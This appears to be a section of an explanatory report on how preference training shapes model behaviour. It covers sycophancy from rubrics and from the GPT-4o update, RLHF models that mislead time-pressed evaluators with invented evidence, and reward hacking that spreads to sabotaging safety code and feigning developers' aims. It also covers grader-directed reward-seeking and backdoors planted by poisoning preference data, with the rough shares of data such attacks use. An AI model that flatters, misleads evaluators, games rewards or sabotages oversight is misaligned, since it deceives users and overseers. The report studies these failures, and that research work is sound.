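Shapira and colleagues see their results as support for replacing human labels with written rules or model judgments, which need not inherit annotators' biases. But written rules can introduce the same bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked Claude Opus to write grading rubrics for values such as supportiveness and empathy, without mentioning sycophancy. The rubric for social harmony included an instruction to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

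One experiment tested 20 values that seemed likely to encourage inappropriate agreement. For each value, 3-billion-parameter Llama policies were trained with GRPO on two rubrics, one rewarding the value and one rewarding its opposite. After 1,000 steps, the policies rewarded for the values agreed inappropriately on 39.9% of test prompts, compared with 36.9% for those rewarded for the opposites and 37.9% for those trained with a neutral judge. The difference between the two rubrics had the same direction for all 20 values and grew from 0.3 percentage points at step 10 to 3.0 at step 1,000. This is still a modest effect for values selected to produce it, and 20 randomly chosen values had effects in both directions. A developer who writes a rubric for kindness can reduce the risk by stating that a kind answer still corrects errors.

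### The GPT-4o update

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, flatter users, validate their doubts, fuel their anger and urge impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear, and the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday 28 April it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

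OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* attributes the model's sycophancy to too much weight on short-term feedback. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), which OpenAI published days later, explains that the update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial separately, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

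For example, suppose a flattering answer scores 1 point lower than a candid one under the original reward, and each of three changes raises the flattering answer's relative score by 0.4. The candid answer still leads by 0.6 with any one change and by 0.2 with any two. With all three, the flattering answer leads by 0.2, and training pushes the policy toward flattery. OpenAI has not published the real weights or an experiment that removes one change at a time, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

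The tests before release gave mixed warnings:

| Check | Result |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of ability and behaviour | Generally good |
| Trial with a small number of users | Users seemed to like the model |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some said the behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy before release | None existed |

OpenAI released the update because users in the trial had responded well. But the trial could not have settled whether the update made the model too flattering, because it relied partly on the same kind of approval that the new reward signal measured. People who enjoy flattery tend to approve of it in both training and testing.

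OpenAI then said it would treat behavioural problems, including deception and unreliability, as grounds for blocking a release, even when the evidence is qualitative and user trials look good. It also promised to add tests for sycophancy, give more weight to hands-on testing, let some volunteers try certain models early, and announce even subtle updates along with their known limitations. Neither account measures whether these procedural commitments work.

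OpenAI also noted that memory of earlier conversations sometimes made the sycophancy worse, though it had no evidence of a broad effect. Bhattacharjee and colleagues later tested this on 14 models by putting a one-paragraph profile of the user just before the question. The profile raised inappropriate agreement in all 14, by 7.0 points on average and by 21.4 in GPT-4o Mini. The profiles and questions were synthetic, so these figures are not rates for real users, but the results show that sycophancy can increase after training.

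### What flattering advice does to people

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied advice about personal conduct, where there is often no fact to check. They compared 11 models with human judgments. On average, the models endorsed the writer's actions in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts in which the forum's community had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models also endorsed 47% of a set of harmful actions that included deception and forgery.

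The headline figure, that AI models affirm users 49% more often than people do, is apparently a difference in percentage points. Humans endorsed 39% of actions in general advice questions and, by construction, 0% in the Reddit posts, and a relative increase from zero is undefined. The rates also count only replies that clearly took a side. For the harmful actions, only 1,432 of the median model's 6,560 replies did, so the 47% endorsement rate does not mean that models endorsed those actions in nearly half of all replies.

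The researchers then ran three preregistered experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. Each participant saw either advice that endorsed the user's conduct or advice that disapproved of it. The table shows how much the endorsing advice changed people's average ratings:

| Experiment | Participants | Feeling of being in the right | Willingness to apologise or make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
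| Imagined dilemma, warm or neutral tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dilemma, adviser described as human or AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Live chat about a real past conflict | 800 | +25% | −10% |

Neither a neutral tone nor telling people that the advice came from an AI reduced the effect on these two ratings. People also rated the endorsing answers 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the model more. In the first and third experiments, they were 13% more likely to say they would use it again. According to Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026), participants rated the two kinds of AI as equally objective, so many may not have noticed the flattery.

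The experiments had no neutral adviser because people tended to read neutral answers as approval, so some of the difference could come from criticism making people more willing to apologise. The experiments also measured feelings and intentions after a single exchange. However, in an exploratory analysis of letters that participants wrote to the other person, 75% contained an apology or admission of fault after disapproving advice, compared with 50% after endorsing advice.

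The quality ratings are a problem for preference training. The people in the live chat had every reason to care about the advice, since it concerned their own lives, yet they preferred the version that made them less willing to repair the relationship. More careful labels from the same people would not remove that preference. A developer would need to ask a different question, such as whether the advice covered the other person's side, or measure later how things turned out.

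### Answers that convince without being right

People can also prefer a wrong answer because they have no time to find the error. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. The tasks were answering questions about long passages and writing programs, both with known solutions. Evaluators had 3 to 10 minutes to decide whether an answer was correct.

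After RLHF, the answers persuaded evaluators more often but were no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that evaluators accepted rose by 24.1 percentage points on the reading questions and 18.3 on the programs. The trained model supported wrong answers with invented or selective evidence, and it wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests an evaluator was likely to try. Nobody had trained it to mislead, but if an evaluator approves some wrong answers, training on that approval favours whatever features those answers share.

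The time limit is central to the experiment because commercial annotators also work under time pressure. It is also the main limitation, since an evaluator with an afternoon, a search engine and a full set of unit tests would catch many of these errors. The result covers two tasks and does not show how common the effect is in deployed models. It does show that a rise in approval is not enough on its own as evidence of improvement, even when the approval comes from real people. Wen and colleagues also tried a probing method that detects deliberately planted deception from a network's internal signals, but it did not generalize to this unintended kind.

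The weakness here is in the human check itself, so even a reward model that copied evaluators perfectly would have it. This differs from the case in which a reward model's preferences led small policies to invent facts.

### What else a flawed reward can teach

A policy that learns to exploit one reward may also behave worse in other situations. The two main studies of this effect look at reinforcement learning in general, mostly on coding tasks, rather than preference training specifically.

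In November 2025, Anthropic published *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, by MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it in real coding environments where it could cheat in those ways. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious actors and pretending to share its developers' aims. When they asked it to work on code for safety research, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time.

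Ordinary RLHF on chat-style prompts made the model behave well in chat, but the misconduct persisted when it worked as an agent with tools. A developer who tested only conversation would have thought the problem solved. Three measures worked:

- Preventing the cheating in the first place.
- Using a wider variety of prompts in safety training.
- Telling the model during training that exploiting the reward was acceptable in that setting. It still cheated, but misconduct elsewhere fell by 75–90%.

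The third result suggests that the spread depends on whether cheating breaks the rules in context. If the prompt permits cheating, training on it does less to strengthen the association between cheating and breaking rules. The researchers gave the model knowledge of how to cheat and selected vulnerable environments, so the study shows that such a spread can occur, but not how often it occurs in ordinary training.

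OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that evaluates AI models, studied whether training makes a model act on its beliefs about what a grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented articles and textbooks. For the first copy, these documents implied that graders reward one coding style and that another authority, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite style. For the second copy, they swapped the two preferences. The measure is

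grader gap = how often the first copy uses the style − how often the second copy does

If the first copy uses the style 70% of the time and the second 30%, the gap is 40 points in the grader's favour. A model that ignores both authorities scores 0, however often it uses the style, and one that follows the other authority scores below 0.

The researchers applied this to checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capability, without safety training. The grader gap tended to grow during training, while gaps between other authorities stayed close to zero. In two honesty tests, one of which required breaking a promise to complete a task, the late checkpoint's behaviour depended far more than the early one's on whether it believed the grader rewarded honesty. A good score on such a test might therefore reflect the model's belief about what the grader rewards. The full paper, *Measuring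 Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), reports that explicit reasoning about feedback and oversight also increased across the o3 checkpoints.

Two checks support the measure. Training an open model to exploit rewards raised its gap from 33 to 86 points, and models trained to please a particular authority showed the largest gap for that authority. The main finding comes from a single training run, and safety training might have changed that result. Reasoning about a grader also does not always lead a model to obey it. In a separate test, GPT-5.5 chose against the grader's stated preference more often than the o3 checkpoints did.

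### Poisoned preference data

People can also mislabel data deliberately. Developers often use public preference data, and some collect ratings from large numbers of unknown users. An attacker who contributes to either source could try to plant a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a particular trigger.

Published results differ on how much data an attacker must corrupt. *SAFER* (2025) cites two tests. In one, poisoning 0.5% of the preference data planted a harmful backdoor through DPO. In the other, flipping 0.3% of the labels manipulated the model and got past conventional defences. In a dataset of 160,000 pairs, those shares are 800 and 480 pairs. In *Best-of-Venom* (2024), a small number of poisoned examples made a model mention a chosen name favourably or unfavourably, succeeding more than 95% of the time in many experiments. The attack altered both the supervised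 data and the reward model's training data.

By contrast, Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, called RLHF "surprisingly robust" to their attacks, even though they assumed that nobody checked the labels and that the reward model and PPO used the same prompts. A theoretical analysis cited in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also suggests that an attacker may have to add a lot of poisoned data. These studies differ in the goal of the attack, the choice of examples and the training method, so no single percentage of poisoned data can serve as a general danger threshold. Even without a trigger, a small share of the data can matter, as when a few hundred pairs taught a reward model to prefer bold text.

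There is less evidence on defences. *Best-of-Venom* examined keeping the reward model's data separate from the supervised data, so that one contaminated source cannot affect both stages. *SAFER* notes that other researchers have proposed filtering with heuristics or ensembles. For flipped labels, *Is poisoning a real threat to LLM alignment?* (2024) lists methods that use differential privacy to limit the influence of any single example, or that compare each label with those of similar examples.

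Methods that catch careless annotators may miss an attacker. PrefCleanBench did not include deliberately poisoned data, and a poisoned pair can closely resemble a genuine one. Repeating questions doesn't help if the attacker answers them consistently. Accuracy on ordinary held-out pairs may stay high because those pairs don't contain the attacker's trigger. Developers who accept labels from strangers therefore have reason to record each label's source, so they can remove a suspect source's labels and retrain.
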